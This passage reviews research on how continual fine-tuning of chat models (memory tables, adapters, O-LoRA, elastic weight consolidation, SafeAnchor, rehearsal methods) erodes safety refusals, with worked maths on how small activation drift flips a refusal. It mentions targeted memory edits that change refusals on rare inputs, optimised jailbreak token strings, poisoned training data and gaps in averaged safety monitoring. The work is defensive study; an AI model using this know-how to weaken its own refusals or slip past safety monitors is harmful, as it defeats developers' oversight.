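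| Memory table | 25.2% | 26.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Shared adapter | 45.5% | 97.3% | 24.9% | 38.9% |
| Merged adapters | 45.0% | 64.4% | 25.1% | 35.0% |

Generic drift on maths stayed between 21% and 26% with the memory table, while the shared adapter's roughly doubled. The merged route's drift peaked at 76% after the fifth language and then fell back. With the memory table, each later language still moved the maths activations, but the next largely moved them back. If the seven changes had been at right angles to one another, the final drift would have been about 69%. Wu regards this cancellation as the most important property for a model that learns indefinitely. The design does not guarantee it, and seven tasks of the same kind, in one order and with one random seed, are weak evidence that it would continue through hundreds of unrelated tasks.

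Drift also predicts damage poorly. The released model solved 55.5% of the maths problems. After training on the seven languages, the memory route solved 53.1%, the shared adapter 25.0% and the merged route 73.4%. The merged route improved most despite having the second-largest drift. Much of the change came from formatting, since the scoring program could not parse 56 of the released model's answers, 59 of the memory route's, 96 of the shared adapter's and 33 of the merged route's. On code, the memory route still solved all 51 problems that the released model had solved, while the shared adapter lost seven and the merged route lost six.

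### Forgetting inside the table

| Where the learning went | Old-task drift | Rise in loss on earlier languages | Fall in accuracy on earlier languages | Final accuracy, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 39.2% | 0.305 | 7.3 points | 56.9% |
| Shared adapter | 38.3% | 0.300 | 11.7 points | 65.8% |
| Merged adapters | 29.8% | 0.157 | 7.0 points | 69.0% |

The memory table forgot earlier languages as badly as the shared adapter did when measured by loss, which rises as the model finds the correct answer less likely. Its accuracy fell less, but partly because it started lower. Just after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 questions right, compared with 31 or 32 with an adapter. In Navajo it got 6 right, compared with 23.

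Performance on the earlier languages fell because training on later ones overwrote the table rows they relied on. All seven languages used the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's turn begins and ends, and training on each language rewrote the rows for it. By the ninth layer, soon after the model reads the table, activations on questions in the earlier languages had drifted by 31%, compared with 4% on generic prompts.

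Wu then ranked the 18 combinations of route and earlier language by old-task drift and by rise in loss, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. Generic drift did not predict forgetting, since the route with the least generic drift caused about as much forgetting as the route with the most. A separate experiment gave Llama-3-8B, which has no table of its own, a new one that started at zero. The correlation there was 0.71, and the table again had the least generic drift but not the least forgetting. This comparison is less controlled, because the merged adapters trained on more data than the other two routes. In both models, the 18 points come from only six languages, so they are not independent.

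Wu concludes that new knowledge should go only into the table. In Wu's view, this moves the interference between tasks out of the core weights and into the memory, where a developer can inspect the changed rows and undo them. Wu's suggested remedies include keeping the template rows fixed, giving new material more rows, and setting separate update rules for each row, but Wu did not test any of them. In the experiments, merged adapters learned and retained the languages better, so the case for the table depends on its drift staying flat for far longer than seven tasks.

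### Why a small drift can flip a choice

The output head holds one list of numbers, or head vector, for each possible next token. The score of token y is u_y · h plus a constant, where u_y is its head vector. The margin between y and a rival token c is the difference between their scores. All three routes leave the head frozen, so if training moves h by e, the head vectors and constants are the same before and after, and

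new margin = old margin + (u_y − u_c) · e

This relation is exact. Only the part of the drift along the difference between the two head vectors affects the choice between the two tokens.

Suppose h has two numbers and the model is choosing the first word of its reply to a harmful request. The head vector for "Sorry" is (1, 2), the one for "Sure" is (−1, 2), and the constants are zero. With h = (0.5, 10), "Sorry" scores 20.5 and "Sure" scores 19.5, a margin of 1, so the model begins to refuse. The "Sorry" vector minus the "Sure" vector is (2, 0).

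A drift of (−1, 0), about 10% of the length of h, changes the margin by −2. The new h is (−0.5, 10), "Sure" wins by 20.5 to 19.5, and the model begins to comply. A drift of (0, −8), about 80% of the length of h, leaves the margin unchanged. The new h is (0.5, 2), both scores fall by 16, and "Sorry" still wins by 1.

Dividing the margin by the length of the difference vector gives the length of the shortest drift that could flip the choice, here 1/2 = 0.5. Whether a longer drift flips it depends on the direction. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, little of a random drift would lie along any particular difference vector. In the Qwen model, where h has 2,560 numbers, it would typically be only about 2% of the drift's length. But training does not push activations in random directions, and a drift that lined up with the single direction along which refusal varies in some chat models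 could do a lot of damage for its size.

On the maths problems in Wu, the memory route left the median margin of the reference solution's first token almost unchanged, at +0.04, while the shared adapter lowered it by 4.35. Some individual choices still flipped under the memory route. That token had been the released model's top choice on only 10 of the 128 problems, and after the memory route's training another token had overtaken it on 4 of those 10. The sample is tiny, and on code none of 60 such choices changed.

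### Rare inputs and low averages

Wu did not measure safety. The prompts are maths problems, programming problems and inflection questions, and the results include no refusal rate or honesty test for either model, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference.

Average drift can hide a few badly affected prompts. In Wu's data, the memory route's median maths drift was 13%, but one prompt in twenty drifted by 58% or more. Drawing the prompts from real traffic would help only a little, because a random sample can miss rare requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a sample of 192 prompts, the size of Wu's generic set, would have about a four in five chance of containing none.

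The generic prompts also had no chat template. Harmful requests to a deployed chat model come inside one, so the model would look up the same template rows that training on each language rewrote. Drift on harmful requests could therefore be closer to the 39% that Wu measured on old languages than to the figures for maths and code, though these requests otherwise have little in common with an inflection exercise.

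The gate adds another reason to look at rare inputs separately. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's gate was about 0.04 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the pieces of the title. When they compressed the tables to one bit per number, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the best-known quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 6.2 points on the least-known quarter. A trained change to the row for an unusual chemical name should likewise affect the model more, each time the model reads it, than an equal change to the row for a common phrase.

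*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberate changes confined to the same Qwen model's memory components altered its refusals on rare inputs and left its other behaviour nearly unchanged. The table's rows stayed frozen in that test, so it does not show what Wu's route would do.

For a particular request, an N-gram memory can in principle give a firmer assurance than any average. If processing the request and the model's old refusal involves no reads from changed rows, every score stays exactly the same, and a developer can check this from the text without running the model. Few exchanges would pass this check. An exchange of 100 tokens makes 1,600 reads, and if the hash functions spread N-grams evenly over the table, about three would land on changed rows by accident after Wu's seven languages. Any chat exchange would also fail because of the chat template's rows,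 unless the developer had kept them fixed.

For the remaining requests, the developer could measure the drift and the margin on the harmful prompts themselves, at each token of the old refusal. Rerunning the prompts and counting refusals is simpler, but the count stays the same until a refusal flips, whereas the margins would show which refusals had come close to flipping.

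## A chat model adapted in turn to medicine, law and code

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used adapters to train two chat models on medical, legal and programming data in turn, and tested their safety after each step. General knowledge barely changed, but the safety score fell by more than half. Adapters' reputation for causing little forgetting comes from experiments that measured skills rather than refusal of harmful requests.

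### Why adapters have a reputation for forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B to write code or do maths. They used either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. In each case they compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

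On programming text, the adapter learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, which matches the paper's title. After training on 20 billion tokens, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the old tests. The rank-256 adapter solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. On maths text, the adapter learned less without forgetting less. It solved at most 20.3% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning, and both models ended at about 61% on the old tests.

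As Biderman and colleagues point out, a model that changes less will obviously forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. On programming questions and answers, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less. On maths questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Adapters of higher rank generally learned more and forgot more. The starting model was the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no chat or safety training and so had no trained refusals to lose.

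Later work found conditions in which adapters forget more than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the weight matrices that the two methods produce. Any matrix can be split into a set of directions, each with a strength that measures how much the matrix amplifies an input along it. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the existing strong directions. Adapter training often adds a new strong direction unlike any of the old ones, which the paper calls an intruder dimension. A direction is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold (the similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). Such a direction can exist even though the original directions span the whole space. In a matrix 4,096 wide, for example, a direction made up equally of all the original ones has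 a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

Intruder dimensions appear to cause forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained adapters at several learning rates, the number of intruders rose with the amount of forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, adapters caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. When the researchers reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix of a Llama model trained on maths to 30% of its strength, forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%.

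Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. At every adapter rank, the model forgot earlier tasks faster than with full fine-tuning, and it forgot them fastest at the lowest ranks. They conclude that keeping many separate adapters is safer than combining them. In the seven-language experiment on Qwen, merged adapters retained the earlier languages best, but that experiment did not test full fine-tuning.

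### Three fields in a row

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. They trained for three passes over 5,000 examples from each field: medical exam questions, legal reasoning tasks and requests for code. The adapters had rank 16 and covered only the attention layers. The team repeated everything with five random seeds.

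Their safety score averages three tests:

safety = (H + T + (100 − B)) / 3

where H is the percentage of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench that the model refuses, T is its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and B is its score on BBQ, a test of social bias. A model that refuses 90% of the requests, scores 60 for truthfulness and has a bias score of 10 gets (90 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 80. If it then refuses only 60% and nothing else changes, the score falls by only 10 points, to 70.

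The domain score combines tests in the three new fields. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The last column of the table gives the safety points lost per domain point gained, to account for methods that protect safety by learning less.

| Method (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Safety | Domain | MMLU | Safety lost per domain point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 | – |
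| Plain adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 | 1.95 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 1.85 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 1.95 |
| Vaccine | 58.9 | 58.6 | 44.5 | 1.59 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 | 1.54 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 | 1.17 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 1.14 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 | 0.27 |

With plain adapters, the model lost 52% of its safety score and 3% of its MMLU score. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions earns about 25 points, so the model lost closer to 6% of its score above chance, which is still far less than the safety loss. Mistral behaved in the same way, with its safety score falling from 88.7 to 39.2 and its MMLU score from 56.3 to 54.9. A developer who tracked only general knowledge would have seen little sign of the safety loss.

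Llama's safety score fell with each field, to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. When Guo and colleagues added finance and then science, it fell to 32.7 and 24.9. The order of the first three fields made little difference, as all six arrangements ended between 40.5 and 44.9.

Elastic weight consolidation and O-LoRA, continual-learning methods designed to keep a network from losing earlier tasks, did little for safety here. Relative to how much it learned, O-LoRA lost as much safety as plain adapters did. The other methods in the table target safety directly. Vaccine prepares the model before adaptation so that later changes disturb it less, Safe LoRA corrects the adapter after training, and SafeGrad removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Mixing safety examples into each field's data, the simplest form of rehearsing refusals, did nearly as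 well as SafeGrad.

### Why protecting old tasks did not protect refusals

Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), slows down learning in the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the error to minimise when learning task B after task A as

L = L_B + sum over all weights i of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

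where L_B is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after task A, and λ sets how strict the protection is. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's answers on task A are to that weight. In practice, it is the average of a squared gradient over examples from task A.

Suppose task A is medicine and λ is 1. One weight has F = 4 and another has F = 0.01. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the error, while moving the second by 0.5 adds only 0.00125. Suppose also that the second weight helps the model decline requests for malware, and no medical answer depends on it. Training on law can then move it with almost no penalty. The method does work for its intended purpose. In a replication that shares the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025)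 confirmed on small image-recognition tasks that it greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

The data used to estimate importance determine what such a penalty protects. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to adapters, which then preserve about four points more of the original model's performance than plain adapters do. The benefit was greater when the importance estimate used a broader collection of datasets. The choice of background text limits sparse memory fine-tuning in the same way.

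O-LoRA keeps tasks apart by direction instead. As *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) describes it, each task gets its own adapter, the earlier adapters stay fixed, and the new one must learn in directions that the earlier ones do not use. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes the requirement for task t as

B_iᵀ B_t = 0 for every earlier task i

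where B is the half of the adapter that writes to the layer's output. Training enforces this approximately, by adding the squared size of B_iᵀB_t to the error.

Suppose a layer has three output numbers and, as before, the model declines a request when the third is high enough. If the medical adapter has B₁ = (1, 0, 0), it changes only the first number. A law adapter with B₂ = (b₁, b₂, b₃) then has B₁ᵀB₂ = b₁, so the penalty is b₁². This discourages the law adapter from changing the first number but puts no limit on changes to the third. The penalty doesn't protect the original safety training, because it covers only directions that earlier adapters use and that training is in the core weights. The first task has no earlier adapter, so O-LoRA is the same as plain adapter training at the step where plain adapters lost their first 13 points of safety.

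### A second test, in which O-LoRA helped

This reasoning explains why neither method guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that they always fail. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer chat models with rank-32 adapters on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They measured safety by attack success, the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers, averaged over the four stages. The table also shows how much, on average, later training changed accuracy on earlier tasks.

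| Model | Attack success, plain adapters | Attack success, elastic weight consolidation | Attack success, O-LoRA | Change on earlier tasks, plain adapters | Change on earlier tasks, O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.4% | 16.5% | −1.7 | −8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.2% | 23.3% | +0.2 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 14.1% | 6.8% | −18.5 | −12.4 |

O-LoRA roughly halved attack success on all three models, whereas in the Guo experiment it recovered only 5 of the 48 points of safety lost. Elastic weight consolidation helped a lot on Qwen2.5 but only slightly on the other two models. On HarmBench, Llama-3.1 answered more harmful requests with elastic weight consolidation than with plain adapters (31.0% against 27.8%).

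The Qwen2.5 results are the best evidence that how well a model retains earlier tasks is separate from how well it keeps refusing harmful requests. On that model, O-LoRA forgot earlier tasks more than any other method Bach and colleagues compared on this measure, yet its attack success was less than half that of plain adapters. General ability is also a poor guide to safety. On four tests of common sense and reading, the methods mostly differed by one or two points, while attack success on the same model ranged from 10% to 37%.

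It is unclear why the two experiments gave different results for O-LoRA. They used different models, adapter sizes, tasks and safety measures. O-LoRA's attack success on Qwen2.5 also varied widely, averaging 16.5% with a standard deviation of 19.7, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the four stages. An attack rate cannot go below zero, so a spread this wide suggests that one stage was much worse than the rest. That could be the first task, where O-LoRA has no constraint, but the averages are not enough to confirm it.

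Bach and colleagues found that the training examples that produced the largest gradients damaged safety most. These were often questions with very short answers, which a chat model would normally answer at length. Skipping the high-gradient examples cut attack success on Qwen2.5 to 10.2%. Ordinary field-specific data may therefore do harm partly through its format, since training on exam questions with one-letter answers pushes a model strongly away from the conversational style it uses for refusals.

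### How SafeAnchor protects refusals

SafeAnchor builds its protection from examples of safe behaviour, and it protects chosen directions instead of freezing whole layers. Guo and colleagues took 500 pairs of prompts and replies, some of them harmful requests with refusals and others harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of the reply with respect to the adapter's own numbers, listed in one long column. They then averaged over all N pairs:

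F = (1/N) × sum of g gᵀ

This is the Fisher information again, but as a full matrix for each layer. Elastic weight consolidation normally keeps only the diagonal, one value per weight, so it can protect single weights but not combinations of them. The full matrix can show that a refusal depends on two weights changing together.

F is largest in the directions where a small change would most affect the safe replies. Guo and colleagues keep enough of these directions to account for 90% of the total and call the result the safety subspace. About eight were enough, although the adapter on one attention matrix has 131,072 numbers. Some concentration is automatic, because a matrix averaged from 500 examples can't have more than 500 such directions, but a random sample of ordinary training data gave an almost even spread.

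During training on a new field, SafeAnchor removes the part of each gradient that lies in the safety subspace. If V holds the protected directions as its columns, the new gradient is

g_new = g − V Vᵀ g

Suppose an adapter has three parameters, the only protected direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the gradient is (5, 0, 2). The gradient's component along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so SafeAnchor subtracts 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0) and leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2). The result has no component along v, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

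Strict removal slows learning in layers where the new field and refusals depend on the same directions. SafeAnchor therefore adds back a fraction of the removed part, and this fraction shrinks to zero in the layers that matter most for safety. With a fraction of one half, the example becomes (4.1, −1.2, 2). A separate term in the error penalises changes to the model's outputs on the 500 safe examples. Training on each field changes the model, so Guo and colleagues then recompute the protected directions and merge them with the old ones.

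The final component is a monitor that sends the model 200 harmful requests after each field and counts refusals using Llama Guard, a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. If the refusal rate falls below 95% of its original level, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safe examples and the current field's data. This happened 3 times in 15 adaptations.

Guo and colleagues added the components one at a time. Finding the safety subspace without using it barely changed the safety score (44.2, against 43.6 for plain adapters). Strict removal raised it to 79.6 but lowered the domain score from 62.7 to 58.3. Adding back a fraction raised the safety score to 82.4 and recovered most of the lost learning. The output penalty and the monitor added another 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the projection. Recomputing the directions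 after each field also matters, since the full method scored 80.1 without it.

In practice the projection is not exact, because Guo and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The cleaned gradient (3.2, −2.4, 2) then produces a step proportional to (1, −1, 1), which has a component of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 along the protected direction. This could explain some of the safety that SafeAnchor still lost, about 2 points per field. Nobody has tested this, but a simple test would be to project the final step instead of the gradient.

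After five fields, SafeAnchor's safety score was 81.6 and SafeGrad's was 54.3. On Mistral, SafeAnchor scored 82.6 after three fields. Guo and colleagues also attacked the adapted Llama models with strings of tokens optimised to break refusals. SafeAnchor's model still refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for plain adapters. The attack used only 20 optimisation steps instead of the usual 500, so a full attack would succeed more often, but this test compares refusals more directly than the combined score does.

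### How much of the lost safety was refusals?

The safety score averages three tests, and Guo and colleagues report only the average. Plain adapters lost 47.8 points on it, or 143.4 points across the three tests. The refusal rate can fall by at most 100 points, so at least 43.4 points came from lower truthfulness or greater bias. It is hard to see why training on exams, legal tasks and code would worsen truthfulness or bias so much while barely changing the MMLU score.

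The starting average of 91.4 is also odd, because it means the released model scored at least 74 on each test, including TruthfulQA. Bach and colleagues measured TruthfulQA scores of 38 to 43 on newer chat models after adaptation. TruthfulQA can be scored in several ways, so these figures may not be comparable, but the difference is a reason to want the separate results for each test.

The monitor is meant to track a refusal rate, but the paper calculates its threshold of 86.83 from the combined score of 91.4. Both the monitor and the final evaluation use 200 HarmBench prompts. If they are the same prompts, the monitor used part of the test data before the final evaluation. The overlap would matter little, because SafeAnchor scored 83.7 without the monitor.

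In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its new task, and only then measure safety. Otherwise, a method may look safe or unsafe because of settings that no practitioner would use. They trained four chat models with adapters on five harmless datasets, using several adapter settings, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The choice of judge can also distort a safety score.

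On average, the two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. Among the settings that learned best, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 5.1% of the prompts before training and to between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards, depending on the dataset. Guo and colleagues found a much larger loss of safety after training on a single field. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on only one dataset at a time, so their results don't show whether losses accumulate when a model is trained on several in turn.

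After training on school science questions with one-letter answers, the harm rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%. The replies were less alarming than this rise suggests. The model had learned to answer almost everything with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies to harmful requests as unsafe, though answering "C" to a request for a bomb recipe is hardly dangerous. Results also depended on the benchmark. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

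SafeAnchor's first field also consisted of multiple-choice questions, and its monitor uses Llama Guard, so the same error could have occurred there. But the error probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The plain-adapter model still scored 6.08 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.21 for SafeAnchor, so it was not just writing single letters. Training on code afterwards would also have pushed it back towards longer answers.

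Both models in the main experiment have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. Guo and colleagues did not test larger models, but they cite evidence that these revert more strongly to their behaviour before safety training, so the damage could be worse. They also warn that after enough fields a model might run out of directions that do not affect safety, although they saw no sign of this after five. The study is a single preprint, and the Bach experiment, the nearest independent comparison, did not include SafeAnchor. That experiment did confirm that ordinary adapter training on harmless data can raise attack success from a few percent to 37% or 44% on newer models.

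## Treating refusals as an old task to be rehearsed

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unforgotten Safety* that fine-tuning makes a model less safe through catastrophic forgetting. They treat safety training as an earlier task, so methods that protect earlier tasks should protect refusals too. They tested six such continual-learning methods. After training on school maths, a model with an ordinary adapter answered two-thirds of harmful requests, while four of the six methods kept that rate below 3%. Elastic weight consolidation, which had done little for refusals in the SafeAnchor experiment, was the weakest of the six.

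### Safety training as the first of two tasks

The setting is a commercial service in which a provider gives a model safety training, trains it further on data a customer uploads, and hosts the result. The provider controls the training but not the data. Safety training is task 1 and the customer's data are task 2, and the aim is to learn task 2 while keeping the error on task 1 about the same.

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained three base models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They therefore knew exactly what the safety training contained, unlike a company building on someone else's chat model. The customer's data were 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python exercises. Attack success is an average over three sets of harmful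 requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

The baseline, which the paper calls standard fine-tuning, is a rank-8 adapter. Any loss of safety in the baseline therefore happened even though learning was already confined to the adapter.

### How the methods hold on to old behaviour

Learning without forgetting keeps a copy of the safety-trained model and compares the two models on the customer's own prompts. Training minimises

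L = error on the customer's data + β × average of |h(x) − h_safe(x)|²

where h(x) is the model's last hidden activation for prompt x, h_safe(x) is the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no safety examples.

A-GEM (average gradient episodic memory) stores refusals but doesn't train on them. At each step it computes the gradient g on the customer's batch and the gradient g_safe on the stored refusals. Training moves the weights against g, so if g · g_safe is negative, the step would raise the error on the refusals. A-GEM then replaces g with

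g_new = g − (g · g_safe / |g_safe|²) × g_safe

Suppose g = (3, −4) and g_safe = (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5 and |g_safe|² is 5, so A-GEM adds (1, 2) to g and gets (4, −2), which has a dot product of zero with g_safe. The protection is exact only for very small steps. It also covers only the average of the stored refusals, so one refusal can weaken while another strengthens.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests along with z, the scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next token. Its error is

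L = error on the customer's data + λ × average of |f(x) − z|²

where f(x) is the current model's scores on a stored request and λ is the weight on rehearsal. Suppose the old model scored "Sorry" at 20.5 and "Sure" at 19.5, and the new training has moved them to 20.0 and 19.8. The model still refuses, but the penalty is already 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. DER therefore pulls a shrinking margin back before the refusal flips.

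MagMax trains on both tasks in turn and merges afterwards. For each weight, it compares how far the weight moved from the base model after each task and keeps the larger change. If safety training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and training on the customer's data then moved it to 0.47, the changes are +0.08 and −0.03, so MagMax keeps the safety change, multiplied by an overall scaling factor. The last method, refresh learning, mixes stored refusals into the training data and takes a small unlearning step before each ordinary training step.

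The table gives attack success on Llama-2-7B when the customer's data contained nothing harmful.

| Method | Stores safety examples? | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | No | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | No, but needs safety data once to rate each weight | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | No | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
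| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| DER | Yes, with the old model's scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because refresh learning lowered sentiment accuracy by 8 points. DER's losses were small. Its maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%, a difference of 14 questions out of 500 that could be chance. Elastic weight consolidation cut the code score by more than half.

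### Rehearsing refusals and confining updates

In the adapter-only row, confinement alone, which limits how many parameters change, failed badly on maths and code. Adding elastic weight consolidation, which limits how far important weights move, still left attack success on maths at 44.8%.

Stored refusals helped whether or not the model trained on them. DER rehearses them, while A-GEM only uses them to decide which part of an update to block, and the two did about equally well on clean data. A-GEM also confines learning, but it restricts the direction of an update instead of which parameters change, and it needs example refusals to find that direction. Learning without Forgetting was the only method that did well without stored refusals. It constrains the model's outputs on the customer's prompts, which lowered accuracy on maths by 4.4 points.

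DER's success shows that rehearsal works, but it is weaker evidence about why the refusals went missing, because training on refusals would make a model refuse more whatever had caused the loss. In a harder test, with some harmful examples in the customer's maths data, DER needed only 50 stored examples to hold attack success at 3.5%, compared with 2.3% with 250. That so few examples were enough suggests that the model still had the behaviour and needed only a reminder, although refusing is simple enough that 50 examples might teach much of it from scratch. Alssum and colleagues did not run the control that would help separate these explanations, which is to give the same 50 examples to a model that had never had safety training.

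Bach and colleagues favour another explanation for the loss, reversion, in which fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless instructions, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those closest to the median, and measured its KL divergence from the pretrained and safety-trained models. With large gradients, the model ended 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the safety-trained one. With median gradients, the distances were 0.18 and 0.17. Attack success rose from 2.1% before training to 18.4% with large gradients and 5.8% with median gradients. Neither run used safety examples. The differences in distance are modest, but they suggest that the model moves towards a particular older behaviour rather than simply losing a recent one.

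Their account also blames short-answer tasks, but in the Alssum experiment the sentiment task, which asks only for a label, did the least damage.

With adapters, the word "forgetting" can also be misleading. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models on three tasks in a row, and each final model was the released weights plus three adapters. Removing the adapters would restore the released model, so the adapters had overridden its refusals without erasing them. In that setting, rehearsal trains an adapter not to override the refusals.

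### Keeping old refusals or teaching new ones

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two kinds of rehearsal. They trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, summaries of German news and science questions. For each of these three tasks, they mixed the same 500 stored examples, 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones, into 5,000 task examples. In one condition, the model trained on supplied replies, which were refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the others. In another, it trained only to match the released model's scores, as in DER.

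On Mistral, training on supplied replies lowered attack success by an average of 51.1 points compared with the released model, but it also raised refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests by 53.4 points. Matching the old scores lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised these refusals by 5.1. The same contrast appeared on Llama.

Attack success can't fall below zero, so the released Mistral must have answered more than half of the harmful requests before any of this training. Training to match its scores preserved that model, including its flaws, while training on supplied refusals made it safer. A fall in attack success below the starting level therefore suggests that a method has taught something new, and it should count separately from retention. The supplied refusals also led to lower attack success than score matching, even though they rotated the direction associated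 with refusal further from where it started, so a model can keep refusing while its internal representation of refusal changes.

Developers rarely publish their safety training data, so in *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model write its own data for rehearsal. They tell the model that it once refused a request because of a concern such as cybercrime, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the opening words of its reply, so that it continues with an invented request. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 topics gives 19,456 requests before filtering. The model then answers the requests. A classifier, WildGuard, flags unsafe answers, and the model replaces each one with a refusal, prompted by a note that the request is harmful. Generation and filtering take about 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

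The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over four sets of test requests. The figures after training are also averaged over five tasks, and generated examples made up a tenth of the training data for each task.

| Model | Released | After training, no safety examples | After training, with generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
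| Qwen2.5 | 12.4% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 37.3% | 45.5% | 13.7% |

Every model ended safer than it began, which retaining old behaviour alone could not achieve. Fang and colleagues also tried discarding the flagged requests, so that Llama 3 rehearsed only what it already did safely. This reduced its unsafe replies to 5.0%, which recovered about half of the lost safety. Restoring the rewritten refusals lowered the figure to 0.6%, so most of the benefit on Llama 3 came from correcting old mistakes.

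The quality of the examples matters greatly. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's unsafe replies to 31.6%, five times the rate with no safety data. This is less surprising given that Alssum and colleagues took their harmful training examples from the dangerous part of the same dataset. For OLMo 2, whose original safety data are public, the generated examples did as well as the originals (0.5% against 0.6%).

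More rehearsal sometimes made the model less safe. When the generated share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's unsafe replies on one test set after maths training rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suspect that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. The rewritten refusals may instead have run out. They came from less than 10% of the generated requests, so the rest of a larger sample would have to be easy cases.

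### When new data contradict the old

Harmless data contain no examples of how to answer harmful requests. Training on them weakens the model's refusals only as a side effect, and some setting of the weights would satisfy both the customer and the provider. Poisoned data pair harmful requests with helpful answers, but the provider wants the model to refuse such requests, so no setting of the weights can satisfy both.

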